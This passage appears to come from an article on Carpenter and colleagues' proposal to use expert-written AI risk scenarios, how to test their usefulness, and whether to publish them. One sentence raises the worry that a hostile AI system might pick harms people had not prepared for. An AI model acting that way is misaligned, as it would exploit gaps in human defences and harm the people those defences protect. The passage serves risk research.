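Experts' scenarios could be useful even if their probability estimates are poor. A detailed account of an attack shows where someone could stop it, for example when the attacker asks an AI system for help or tries to get into a laboratory. A company can add a cheap safeguard at that point without knowing whether the chance of the attack is one in a thousand or one in a million.

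Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to prove the idea wrong is to try it and see whether it helps anyone manage risk. Researchers could also count how many of the serious AI incidents over the next three years resemble a story that a team had already written, and how many resemble an item on a list that experts drew up in an afternoon. They could also give the same near-term scenarios to the writers and to separate underwriters, and see whose estimates come closer to what happens. If the writers do as well as the underwriters, there is no reason to keep the two jobs separate.

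Publishing the stories in advance would make the first test fair, but criminals could use them. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that a hostile AI system might choose harms that people had not prepared for. The organizers could instead leave dated, sealed copies with an outside body and open them after an incident.
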